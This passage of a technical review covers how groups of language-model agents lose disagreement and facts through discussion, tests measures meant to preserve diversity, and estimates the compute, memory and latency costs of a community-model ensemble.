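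The agents' average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups, while it fell to 0.60 in the solo runs. The groups therefore didn't converge on a compromise, as a balanced group would have if its agents had simply averaged one another's positions. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents reached the same extreme. Someone reading only the final messages would see a nurse, an accountant and a factory worker in firm agreement and couldn't tell that the group had started evenly divided.

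Groups using Qwen never reached complete agreement, while those using Mistral lost 98 per cent of their variance when every member read all the others. Fadel and colleagues sorted the endings into five types, from full consensus to diverse. Chance also affected the ending, as only 8 of the 36 combinations of model, subject and network ended the same way in all three random set-ups. Three countermeasures they tried slowed the loss of variance but did not stop it.

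Pairs of agents also tend to agree. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), two Llama 3.2 3B agents debated 362 topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One agent played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist, and neither was told to seek consensus. Their final statements had an average similarity of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, where 1 is the maximum.

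However, the score compares the meaning of whole texts, not which side they take. One statement for gun control and another against it can score highly because they discuss the same things. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of lost disagreement than a fall in stance variance. Reza also found that two gpt-oss-20B agents with contrarian personas often failed to converge under a neutral moderator, and that a moderator instructed to build consensus brought them closer. An ensemble meant to show disagreement should therefore not use a consensus-building moderator.

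### Losing facts along with positions

A group can also lose the information that made its members disagree. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories:

1. GPT-5 split the background of each issue into short factual statements, with at most 15 in the final list.
2. It marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understood or judged the issue.
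3. It divided the facts into four overlapping sets, each representing what one person might know. Each agent received one set and an instruction to answer yes or no.
4. Each agent wrote an opening post that mentioned all its facts, then discussed the question with the others for three rounds.
5. After each round, a language model identified the facts and the stance in every agent's message.

A fact survives if it still appears in at least one agent's message. If an issue has ten critical facts and only four of them appear anywhere after the last round, the group has kept 40 per cent. These are the average percentages of critical facts that survived three rounds:

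| Model | Dilemmas, everyone reads everyone | Dilemmas, agents in a chain | News, everyone reads everyone | News, agents in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

In the worst cases, GPT-4.1's groups kept about 28 per cent of the critical facts in the news stories, while Qwen 3.5's kept more than 70 per cent. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 per cent. Single-model groups in which everyone read everyone averaged 56 per cent across the same three models, so mixing models may have added little beyond diluting GPT-4.1's heavy losses.

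Some loss is unavoidable, because the agents had to fit their updated view into one paragraph. Wan and colleagues therefore also ran GPT-4.1 agents for three rounds without contact with each other. These agents lost 19 per cent of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 68 per cent when every agent read all the others. Limited space could explain part of the gap, since an agent in a discussion has to respond to the others' points as well as repeat its own facts. But the prompt asked agents to keep their facts as far as possible, and the agents in discussion still dropped most of theirs.

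The facts that survived tended to be more general than those that disappeared. A discussion about vaccination might keep the point that some people have medical exemptions but drop the details of which conditions qualify. GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts gave a misleading picture of the issue for 58 per cent of the news stories and 65 per cent of the dilemmas, up from 34 and 31 per cent after the first round.

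GPT-5 produced both the labels and these judgements, so they are somewhat uncertain. Human annotators agreed with its choice of critical facts about 77 per cent of the time. Firmer evidence of harm comes from uncontroversial dilemmas with known answers, which a single model judged correctly when given the full background. Groups reached the wrong judgement in 19 per cent of these cases.

A group with few facts left may also be easier to mislead. In groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the researchers gave one agent false information and an opposing stance. The falsehood appeared in 59 per cent of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 identified it every time when it could read the whole article. A community model that invents a claim could have the same effect on the rest of an ensemble.

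Stance entropy and the number of facts both fell. Prompting the agents to be stubborn kept stance entropy much higher but hardly changed the number of surviving facts. An ensemble could therefore keep its range of positions while losing the evidence for them.

### Conformity or persuasion

An agent that changes sides may be going along with the others or persuaded by a good argument, or it might have changed its answer even without them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions. Wherever they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about the others, with only the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

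| What the agent did | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no information about the others | 37.0 |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted another agent's after seeing only the answers | 18.5 |
| Adopted another agent's answer only after reading the reasoning | 9.4 |
| Changed in some other way | 2.8 |
| Kept its answer throughout | 32.4 |

More than a third of the answers were unstable before the group had any influence. On the same benchmark, the share was 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. In a separate test with GPT-4o, asking an agent to reconsider changed about twice as many answers as asking it to answer again.

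Among the agents that were stable alone, conformity was about twice as common as persuasion. The method may undercount persuasion, though, because it classes an agent as conforming if seeing the other agents' answers was enough to change its own, even if their reasoning would also have changed it. The reasoning did not reliably improve answers. Of the changes that required it, 30 per cent went from wrong to right, 34 per cent from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

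Hao and colleagues then tested how an agent responds when another agent gives a wrong answer. They used 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed especially likely to be misled. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64 per cent of the time when it came without reasons and 87 per cent of the time when a plausible but false argument accompanied it. The choice of cases inflates these figures, but adding an argument also raised the rate from 20 to 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

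These questions had right answers, so an agent could sensibly defer when several others disagreed with it. On abortion or immigration, a majority's disagreement isn't evidence that the agent is wrong. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, agents read one another's reasoning, which also revealed their positions, so the experiment can't separate conformity from persuasion. Separating them on contested questions would require running the same groups twice, once showing only positions and once showing the reasons too.

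### Drift toward the model's own view

Conformity and persuasion cannot explain the variance that agents lose when they work alone. More likely, the persona's influence weakens and the underlying model returns to its default position. Since all the agents share one model, they would all drift in the same direction.

Wan and colleagues asked each underlying model directly for its view and compared the answer with the majority view of the corresponding group after discussion. The two matched in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the type of issue and the network. On a yes-or-no question, unrelated answers would match roughly half the time, so the model's own view seems to affect the result but doesn't determine it. Some of the matches could also occur because the same model is answering on the same issue, whether or not it drifts back to a default.

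*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) similarly reports that models discussing a topic without an assigned side settle at different levels of support. On a scale from 1 to 5, Grok 4.1 stayed more supportive, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents playing Republicans shifted more than the others, which the researchers interpret as a pull toward a Democratic-leaning default.

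Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured drift more precisely. He recorded how much the confidence of eight models, ranging from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed on a statement after each was shown another agent's confidence. He then used these measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. With the two smallest Qwen models, groups that began with an average confidence of 30 per cent and 70 per cent ended at the same average. Those groups also came to treat popular myths as true, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

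A general tendency to say yes can look like drift toward an opinion. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) guards against this by asking each agent about both a statement and its negation after every round. If an agent agrees with both "immigration should increase" and "immigration should not increase", its answers reflect a tendency to agree rather than a view on immigration.

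Drift alone doesn't explain the results of the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, however, because solo agents became more moderate while those in groups became more extreme. Drift may set the direction of the change, but something in the interaction has to amplify it. Fadel and colleagues didn't check whether the solo agents moved toward the model's own position.

### A small bias that locks in

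Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers an account of the amplification, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, and below a certain temperature a slight push is enough to align them all. Okawa treats agents choosing between two options in the same way. Let *m_t* be the share of agents choosing the first option after round *t* minus the share choosing the second. Leaving out random variation, the next value is

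$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda z\,m_t + b}{T}\right)$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. *λ* is how strongly agents conform, *z* is how many others each one reads, and *b* is the bias they share. *T* is the sampling temperature, and raising it makes a model's choices more random.

The outcome depends mostly on whether *λz/T* is above or below 1. Suppose a group starts evenly split and *b/T* is only 0.05. If *λz/T* is 2, *m* rises to 0.05, 0.15, 0.33, 0.62, 0.86 and 0.94 over six rounds, by which point 97 per cent of the agents have chosen the same option. If *λz/T* is 0.5, *m* never exceeds about 0.10. In a small group, the change between these patterns is gradual because chance has more influence.

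Okawa tested this on tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I or deciding whether Jane or John should do a job. At low temperatures, even a weak bias made groups nearly unanimous, often within a few rounds. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek reached weaker consensus than groups of identical models. The agents saw only one another's choices, so a group can settle on one choice without any agent making an argument.

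Unlike simple averaging, this account explains why balanced groups could end at an extreme, but it fits other evidence less well. If it is right, agents should lock in more easily when they read more of the other agents' messages. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, agents in the network of two blocks read about a quarter as many messages as those in the fully connected one, yet they ended up all on one side about as often (20 and 21 of 36 runs). Okawa's own results are also puzzling, because her estimates of conformity were below zero for the GPT models, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents locked in.

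The evidence best supports the explanation that members share a leaning from their underlying model, and that reading one another's messages amplifies it. For contested questions, it is still unknown how much of that amplification comes from conformity and how much from persuasion. If this explanation is right, members whose underlying leanings differ should keep disagreeing longer, because their biases would partly cancel out.

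### Does it matter who reads whom?

The findings on networks seem to conflict. Okawa found weaker consensus when agents read fewer of the others, but Dhayalkar concluded that the network hardly matters after running groups of 12 real agents connected in a ring, a star or a small-world network, or all to one another. Changing the network moved a group's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

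Dhayalkar's agents heard from one neighbour per round in every network, so the network changed whom they heard from but not how many. In Okawa's experiments, removing links meant each agent read fewer answers. The two studies' results are compatible if the number of messages matters more than the pattern of links.

Fadel and colleagues varied both at once. Fully connected groups ended with less variance than small-world groups in 24 of 36 comparisons and more in 10. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the agents' declared positions, and they don't claim that network structure had an effect. Fact survival shows no consistent pattern either. GPT-4.1 lost more critical facts in a chain than when every agent read every other agent, but the arrangement made almost no difference for the other two models.

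How agents word their messages may deserve more attention than the network connecting them. In Dhayalkar's simulations with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, average final confidence was 0.30 when agents stated their views assertively and 0.61 when they hedged, with everything else the same. Community models differ in tone, so one trained on a combative forum could influence the others for reasons unrelated to its arguments. However, most of the statements he tested were factual, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

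In a small ensemble, the choice of model is therefore likely to matter more than which members read each other's messages. Limiting how many messages each member reads may still help, and it reduces the computation needed for the discussion.

### Would community models converge too?

Most of these experiments used prompted agents that shared one model, and much of the evidence on contested questions comes from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A community ensemble has separately trained members, so it may behave differently.

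Qian's results show that models don't always converge, but the models tested had no assigned positions and probably disagreed little to begin with. Some shifts were also too small to change an answer, so a measure that counts only chosen options would miss them. In 46 of 55 cases, Qwen3.8-27B lowered its rating of its own earlier position from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" after another model challenged it.

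*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test of fine-tuning. The researchers recruited 2,832 US residents and put them in groups of four to discuss one of 107 controversial topics. Dropping groups with incomplete or off-topic answers left 2,788 people. Each participant recorded a private opinion on a six-point scale, posted publicly, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and then recorded a private opinion again. The researchers simulated these groups with agents, each given one participant's demographic details, initial opinion and first post. The table shows the change in the spread of positions within a group, measured as a standard deviation. A more negative number means more convergence.

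| Group | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B agents | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B agents after fine-tuning | −0.11 | −0.06 |

People converged a little too, so an ensemble that lost no disagreement would be less realistic than one that lost some. The ordinary agents' private opinions converged more than three times as much as people's did. Fine-tuning the model on other groups' discussions removed most of this excess, and did the same for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-7B.

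One participant, for example, began by calling mainstream news biased and untrustworthy, and still thought so at the end. The ordinary agent playing this person wrote that it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned agent still expressed distrust.

This is encouraging, but Chuang and colleagues trained one shared model on records of conversations in which people kept their views. Community models learn from news articles and forum posts, which could teach them what a community believes without teaching them how its members respond to disagreement.

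No published study appears to have put separately fine-tuned community models into a discussion and measured how much disagreement survived. Disagreement might survive better among these models than among prompted personas, because a persona prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model reads as the transcript grows, while fine-tuned weights affect every word the model writes. But fine-tuned models might also converge. All six default models in *Modular Pluralism* started from the same version of Mistral-7B and had only light training, so they probably still share much of its default view.

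A direct test would compare a group of the six community models with a group of six copies of the original Mistral-7B, prompted with descriptions of the same communities. Each group would go through the same questions twice, first with members rereading only their own messages and then with members reading one another's. The difference between the runs would show how much disagreement each group loses through interaction. Both groups should start with about the same variance, because a group that begins in near agreement will always seem to lose little.

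## Slowing the loss of disagreement

A group of models loses much of its disagreement when the models read one another's messages, so a designer should first ask whether they need to exchange messages at all. If they do, several measures can slow the loss, though none of the discussion methods tested so far has reliably prevented it.

### No exchange, or a record of the first answers

*More Is Not More* (2026) measured how much personas widen the range of opinions a model produces. When each persona developed its answer alone over three turns, adding personas raised opinion coverage by 82 per cent. When the same personas discussed the question, the gain was only 15 per cent. On one question, their answers merged into a single account in which childhood forms people's attitudes, the media reinforce them, and exposure to other views is the remedy.

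Without discussion, however, ensemble members can't test one another's reasons. A compromise is to hold the discussion but save each member's opening answer and show it beside the later one. Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting judgements before any exchange and treating later rounds as a source of arguments, not as votes. When the answer is a forecast of how views are distributed in a population, only the opening answers should count, because that population hasn't heard the discussion.

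*Minority Sentinel* (2026) also makes each agent state in every round whether it changed its position and why, and stops the debate after two rounds to limit convergence. Public messages alone are an unreliable record of agents' opinions. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) compared agents' opinions before and after a discussion and found that lone dissenters were the most likely to switch to the group's view. Even those that kept their original opinion expressed a different one during the discussion about half the time. Agents' opinions before and after a debate should therefore be recorded from private answers.

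### Three changes to the prompts

Fadel and colleagues repeated their 108 group discussions with each of three strategies, using the same stance agents and networks.

*Private Anchor* has each agent write a private reply that no other agent sees, then a public one. The public prompt tells the agent how much to rely on its own view, from 75 to 95 per cent. The figure rises to 95 per cent when several neighbours have just shifted their views in the same direction without giving a reason.

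*Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate* (OBMRD) changes what an agent reads and when its position can move:

1. The system removes names, merges near-duplicate messages and groups the rest by side. It adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason.
2. If a side has shrunk to 30 per cent or less, the agent sees that side's messages from the previous two rounds again.
3. The agent answers twice, once with the "for" arguments first and once with the "against" arguments first.
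4. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds, and isn't neutral, reads an argument for the opposite side and answers again.

The third step matters because the order of arguments can change a model's answer. If the two answers would change the agent's position by Δ₁ and Δ₂, its new position is

$$x^{t} = x^{t-1} + s\,\min\big(|\Delta_1|,\,|\Delta_2|\big)$$

Here *s* is 1 if both changes are positive, −1 if both are negative, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent's score is 0.67, or "moderately for". With the "for" arguments first, its new answer scores 0.33, a change of −0.33. With the "against" arguments first, it scores −0.33, a change of −1. Both changes are negative, so the rule applies the smaller one and the agent moves to 0.33. If the answer with the "for" arguments first had stayed at 0.67 or risen to 1, the agent would have stayed at 0.67.

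*Role-Grounding Reasoning* asks each agent to start its reasoning from an observation from its own role, such as a nurse's experience with patients. The prompt also forbids agents from giving agreement as a reason.

| Strategy | Runs that kept more variance (of 108) | Average final variance | Runs classed as unanimous or one-sided | Runs that lost half their variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.113 | 53 | 105 |
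| Private Anchor, public replies | 65 | 0.179 | 46 | 89 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 68 | 0.169 | 36 | 104 |
| OBMRD | 84 | 0.226 | 5 | 91 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 74 | 0.187 | 47 | 84 |

Most groups still lost at least half their variance within ten rounds. The strategies mostly delayed this loss by about one round, but Private Anchor did not delay it in agents' private replies. A delay is useful only if the discussion stops early. The same agents working alone ended with an average variance of 0.324, so even OBMRD recovered only about half of the variance lost through interaction.

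OBMRD's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. Gemma 2 9B scored the agents' positions, but OBMRD also uses it during the discussion to determine which side an argument belongs to and how far an answer has moved. The final variance is calculated from positions that OBMRD's rule has already held back, so part of the gain may come from how it was measured. Private Anchor also uses Gemma during the discussion, to judge whether an agent changed its view for a stated reason. Role-Grounding Reasoning doesn't, so its smaller gain is easier to trust.

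Some of the gains are probably due to chance in the original runs. A group that happened to end with no variance can't end with less when the discussion is repeated, while one that happened to keep a lot will probably keep less. In the ten original runs that lost no more variance than solo agents did, the strategies lowered the variance in 35 of 40 comparisons.

Each strategy also has drawbacks. OBMRD made agents more moderate, and in the groups that had ended unanimous, their median distance from neutral fell from 1.00 to 0.54. An ensemble could therefore keep a spread of mild opinions while losing the strongest ones. Fadel and colleagues suspect that the opposing arguments in step 4 cause the moderation, but they didn't test that step separately. Private Anchor's advantage in public replies shrank by more than half between the second and tenth rounds, and the method requires four or five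 model calls per agent in each round.

With Role-Grounding Reasoning, a simple classifier could identify an agent's job from its last message 74 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent without it. But the groups in which jobs became easier to recognise didn't keep noticeably more variance, so an agent playing a nurse can mention patients in every message and still end up agreeing with everyone else.

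### Members built on different models

Members that share a base model also share its leanings, and changing the discussion rules cannot remove them. Okawa tested mixed groups on a choice between two meaningless symbols, while varying an artificial bias toward one of them. The outcome *m* is again the share choosing one option minus the share choosing the other. Groups of three identical models ended between −0.7 and 0.5, and groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. The largest majority was therefore 85 per cent in the identical groups and 75 per cent in the mixed ones. Okawa attributes this to different models responding differently to the same pressure, so the group can settle at partial agreement.

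Groups with mixed sampling temperatures were also less biased and performed better than groups with a single temperature, both on investment recommendations and on judging pairs of answers. Raising the temperature for all members weakened biased consensus too, but this remedy calls for caution because members that answer at random would keep the variance high without representing anyone.

Combining different versions of one company's model may not add enough diversity. Wan and colleagues found that groups combining GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 kept 36 per cent of the critical facts in news stories, hardly more than groups of GPT-4.1 alone. Groups that mixed models from three companies kept far more, but their final messages still became more alike.

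The main side effect is unequal influence. When *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) put five different models in one discussion, the adaptable ones moved quickly toward their peers' opinions, while those with extreme positions kept more of their original opinions. In a community ensemble, one community could lose influence because its model was built on a more adaptable base model. To check, the designer can swap two communities' base models, retrain, and see whether the discussion then shifts the other way.

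### Hidden names and devil's advocates

Choi and colleagues proposed hiding which answer is a model's own, and measured how often a model switches to a peer's answer when the two disagree. The peer was a copy of the same model, so there was no general reason to trust its answer more. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the peer's answer 80 per cent of the time and kept its own 19 per cent of the time. When the answers were not labelled as its own or the peer's, it switched 51 per cent of the time and kept its own 49 per cent of the time.

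Their theory separates what a model believes from the extra weight it gives to a source:

$$\text{switching rate} - \text{keeping rate} \;=\; \frac{(b_{\text{peer}} - b_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{B}$$

The *b* terms are the model's initial units of belief in each answer, the *w* terms are the units it adds after reading each one, and *B* is the total afterwards. Suppose a model starts with three units for its own answer and two for its peer's, then adds one for its own and four for its peer's. The gap is (−1 + 3)/10 = 0.2, so the model switches more often than it stays. Hiding the labels makes the two weights equal. If the model instead adds one unit for each answer, the gap is −1/7, and it usually keeps the answer that started with more units.

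Hiding the labels reduced harmful changes more than useful ones. On the same medical questions, the rate at which Qwen switched from a right answer to its peer's wrong one fell by 64 per cent, while the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer fell by 15 per cent. Hiding the labels can also make a model that tended to keep its answers switch more often. Mistral-7B's switching rate on school mathematics rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

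Giving every answer equal weight doesn't protect a minority either. If one community model disagrees with five others, its answer counts as only one of six. An ensemble could hide only the community names and let each model see which answer is its own, but the models would still tend to defer to their peers.

Hiding signs of authority may also help. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of personas write research proposals. Groups of junior researchers produced the equivalent of 8.1 distinct proposals, compared with 4.7 for groups of experts from different fields, though the experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality (8.5 against 7.9 out of 10). But when all members had equal standing, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones, so the problem seems to be expertise combined with hierarchy. An ensemble may therefore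 keep more disagreement if no member leads the discussion or is introduced to the others as the expert.

A devil's advocate is a group member whose job is to disagree. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) had a model answer after several scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Adding one participant with a different wrong answer made the model less likely to follow the rest, especially with Gemma 2 and Llama 3. So breaking up a unanimous group helps even when the dissenter is wrong. With Llama 3 8B, dissent helped about as much on opinion questions as on factual ones.

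A real minority is a better source of dissent for a community ensemble than a devil's advocate, who might invent objections that nobody holds. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people assigned to play devil's advocate struggle to argue for points they don't believe. A stance agent may have a similar problem if its training favors the other side. The system could instead draw a second comment from the community that is alone in its position, and keep any devil's advocate's arguments out of the final answer.

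### Reporting several answers instead of one

If the members still converge, the system can avoid treating their agreement as certainty. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, propose "conformal social choice", which reports every answer that remains plausible after a debate. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B:

1. The models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and each gives a probability for every option.
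2. The system averages the three sets of probabilities.
3. It does the same for a set of calibration questions with known answers, and finds a cut-off that the correct option nearly always reaches. With 99 such questions and a target of 95 per cent, the cut-off is the fifth-lowest probability given to a correct option.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

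If the new questions are like the calibration questions, the set includes the correct answer at least 95 per cent of the time on average. The calibration also compensates for growing confidence during the debate. On engineering questions, an option needed an average probability of 2.5 per cent to be included before any exchange, but only 0.5 per cent in the last round.

The models initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions, and on 24 per cent of these they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including the questions on which they agreed on a wrong answer from the start, there were 586 such cases. In 82 per cent of the 586, the set contained more than one option, which gave the user a warning.

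The system also gave many unnecessary warnings. It kept several options in 32 per cent of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer, and it reached a single answer on only 6 per cent of law questions. A much simpler rule, acting only when the top option has an average probability of at least 95 per cent, caught 79 per cent of the wrong agreements with slightly fewer false alarms. Unlike this rule, the full method provides the list of alternatives and the guarantee. The guarantee covers a round chosen in advance, but not stopping as soon as one option remains.

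The third step doesn't work for contested questions. It checks how much probability the models gave the correct answer, and a question such as whether vaccines should be mandatory doesn't have one. A designer could instead draw one survey respondent's answer at random for each calibration question. The set would then include a randomly chosen person's answer about 95 per cent of the time. But it could still omit the views of 5 per cent of people, and they could belong to the same small communities every time. For an Overton answer, it is safer to list every position from the opening answers, even though this provides no statistical guarantee.

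### When convergence is acceptable

A fair objection to all these remedies is that agents should change their minds when they hear better reasons. If they never did, the ensemble would gain nothing from discussion. Chuang and colleagues found that people's private opinions also converge slightly when they talk, so some convergence is normal.

Blocking peer influence indiscriminately also prevents some useful corrections. Hao and colleagues identified the 20 per cent of cases in which an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and prompted the agents in those cases to think independently. Changes from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

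Whether convergence is desirable depends on what the models disagreed about. A model should change its answer if that answer rests on a misreading of the question or a factual error, such as that tetanus spreads from person to person. But if models agree on the facts and differ over how much freedom is worth giving up for safety, none should change its answer just because it is outnumbered.

To tell persuasion from conformity, a designer can save a member's private opening answer and then rerun its revision several times from that same point, under four conditions:

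- with no new information
- with only the other members' positions
- with each distinct argument shown once, without names or a count of supporters
- with text that sounds like reasoning but doesn't address the question

Persuasion is more likely to have caused a change if the change occurs regularly with the real arguments and rarely in the other conditions. The change should also occur when the order of the arguments is reversed. The designer can then prompt the member to name the argument that changed its answer, remove that argument, and run the revision again. If the answer still changes, something else caused the change.

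Experiments by Hao and colleagues show why the extra conditions are worthwhile. When they controlled how many of GPT-4o's four peers were right, its accuracy was 14 per cent with one correct peer and 89 per cent with three, so it rarely sided with a correct minority. In 500 cases chosen for susceptibility, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 65 per cent of the time when a peer only asserted that the answer was correct, and 78 per cent of the time when the peer added generic text that solved nothing. Adding such text lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 24 to 12 per cent, so each base model needs its own test.

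A change that passes this test may still misrepresent the community. A model trained on a religious forum could change its position in response to an argument that the forum's members would reject. The designer should show some members the opening position, the revised one and the argument for the change. If they don't accept the argument, the ensemble should report the opening position as the community's.

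## Working out what an ensemble costs to run

Before an ensemble can answer anything, someone has to collect each community's text and train a model on it. The models occupy memory even when nobody is using them, and every answer takes computation and makes the user wait. As communities change, the designer has to repeat some of the collecting, training and checking. *Modular Pluralism* estimates only the computation, and its estimate leaves out the largest part.

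### The computation for one answer

A language model does about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it reads or writes.

For example, suppose six community models, each with 7 billion parameters, read a 100-token question and each write a 200-token comment. A main model with 70 billion parameters then reads the question and the comments and writes a 400-token answer.

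| Step | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Members read the question and write comments | 1,800 | 0.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Main model reads the comments | 1,200 | 1.68 × 10¹⁴ |
| Main model reads the question and writes the answer | 500 | 0.70 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total | 3,500 | 2.63 × 10¹⁴ |

The main model would have to do the third step anyway, so the ensemble needs about 3.8 times as much computation as the main model alone. The main model's reading of the comments accounts for 87 per cent of the extra computation, and the members account for the other 13 per cent.

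The rule ignores attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) gives formulas that include it. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention adds about 2.5 per cent to the main model's computation here. But attention grows with the square of the text's length, and at 100,000 tokens it would require more computation than everything else combined.

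*Modular Pluralism* argues that the members are not "a huge overhead". It divides their combined size by that of a 405-billion-parameter main model, which gives 6 × 7 / 405, or 10.4 per cent. This is a reasonable estimate of the members' own computation, but it omits the computation the main model needs to read their comments. With a main model of that size, the ensemble in the example would still need about 3.5 times as much computation as the main model alone. A larger main model lowers the percentage but increases the computation needed to read each comment.

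The paper also says that a steerable answer takes 1.7 per cent more computation than a direct one, on the grounds that only one member has to run. But the main model chooses among finished comments, so all six members have to write one, and the main model reads the chosen comment twice. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a steerable answer therefore takes about 4.4 times as much computation as a direct answer.

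Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Ferreira and colleagues tested one that has 109 billion parameters but uses 17 billion at a time. If it were the main model in this example, reading would take much less computation, and the members would account for 38 per cent of the extra computation. The ensemble would need about 4.9 times as much computation as that model alone.

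The simplest way to reduce the cost is to ask for shorter comments. In the original example, halving them to 100 tokens cuts the total from 3.8 to 2.4 times the cost of the main model alone, but leaves less room for reasons in each comment.

### Memory and delay

At the usual 2 bytes per parameter, the main model takes up 140 gigabytes and the six members take up 84 gigabytes in total. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes that an H100, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, rents for $2 an hour. The main model needs two of these chips. Adding the members raises that to four in practice, because three would leave little memory for the text being processed. The minimum rent therefore doubles from about $35,000 to $70,000 a year, however few questions arrive. Storing the members as adapters on one shared base model would avoid most of the increase.

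Users wait only a little longer, because a model reads much faster than it writes. The chip can process many tokens at once during reading because the whole text is already there. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each one. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a guide to running a DeepSeek model, describes reading as compute-intensive and writing as often limited by memory.

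The H100 can fetch about 2.5 terabytes a second in practice. For a single user, the main model on two chips would therefore need about 28 milliseconds per written token, or 11.3 seconds for the answer. The members, three to a chip, would need about 3.4 seconds to write their comments. The main model would then need about 0.2 seconds to read those 1,200 tokens if the chips ran at half their maximum speed. The ensemble would therefore raise the total wait by about a third, from 11.3 to 14.9 seconds, while nearly quadrupling the computation.

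On a busy service, the gap between reading and writing is smaller, because the chip can write a token for many users each time it fetches the weights. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 tokens read and 22,300 written per second on each eight-chip machine. At those speeds, reading the comments would multiply the main model's machine time per answer by about 2.2 and its computation by 3.4. The 2.2 figure is probably the better guide to what a large provider would pay.

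### Training and upkeep

Training takes more computation per token than answering does. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward. Together, the two steps take about 6 operations per parameter per token, or somewhat fewer with LoRA.

Suppose each community supplies 100 million tokens of text. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that text once takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about three hours on one H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $6. The training runs by Chu and colleagues, which took three hours on four processors, would cost $24 per community at the same hourly price per processor.

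People's time is therefore likely to cost far more than the training. Surveying 1,000 community members at a hypothetical $5 each would cost $5,000, about 200 times as much as that $24 run. *Modular Pluralism* reused existing text, so it provides little evidence of what a new community would cost.

Separate models are easier to keep up to date. If one community's views change, the designer can retrain its model and leave the other five alone. Retraining again takes little computation, but someone has to collect the new text and repeat the survey comparison.

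### What a debate adds

Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, give a formula for the number of tokens a debate uses when each agent reads all the replies from the previous round, including its own. If all replies have the same length, it becomes

$$\text{tokens} \;=\; NRQ \;+\; N^2(R-1)L \;+\; NRL$$

Here *N* is the number of agents, *R* the number of rounds, *Q* the length of the question and *L* the length of a reply. The three terms are the tokens used to read the question, read replies and write replies. With six agents, three rounds, a 100-token question and 200-token replies, the total is 1,800 + 14,400 + 3,600 = 19,800 tokens. A single round without discussion takes 1,800 tokens.

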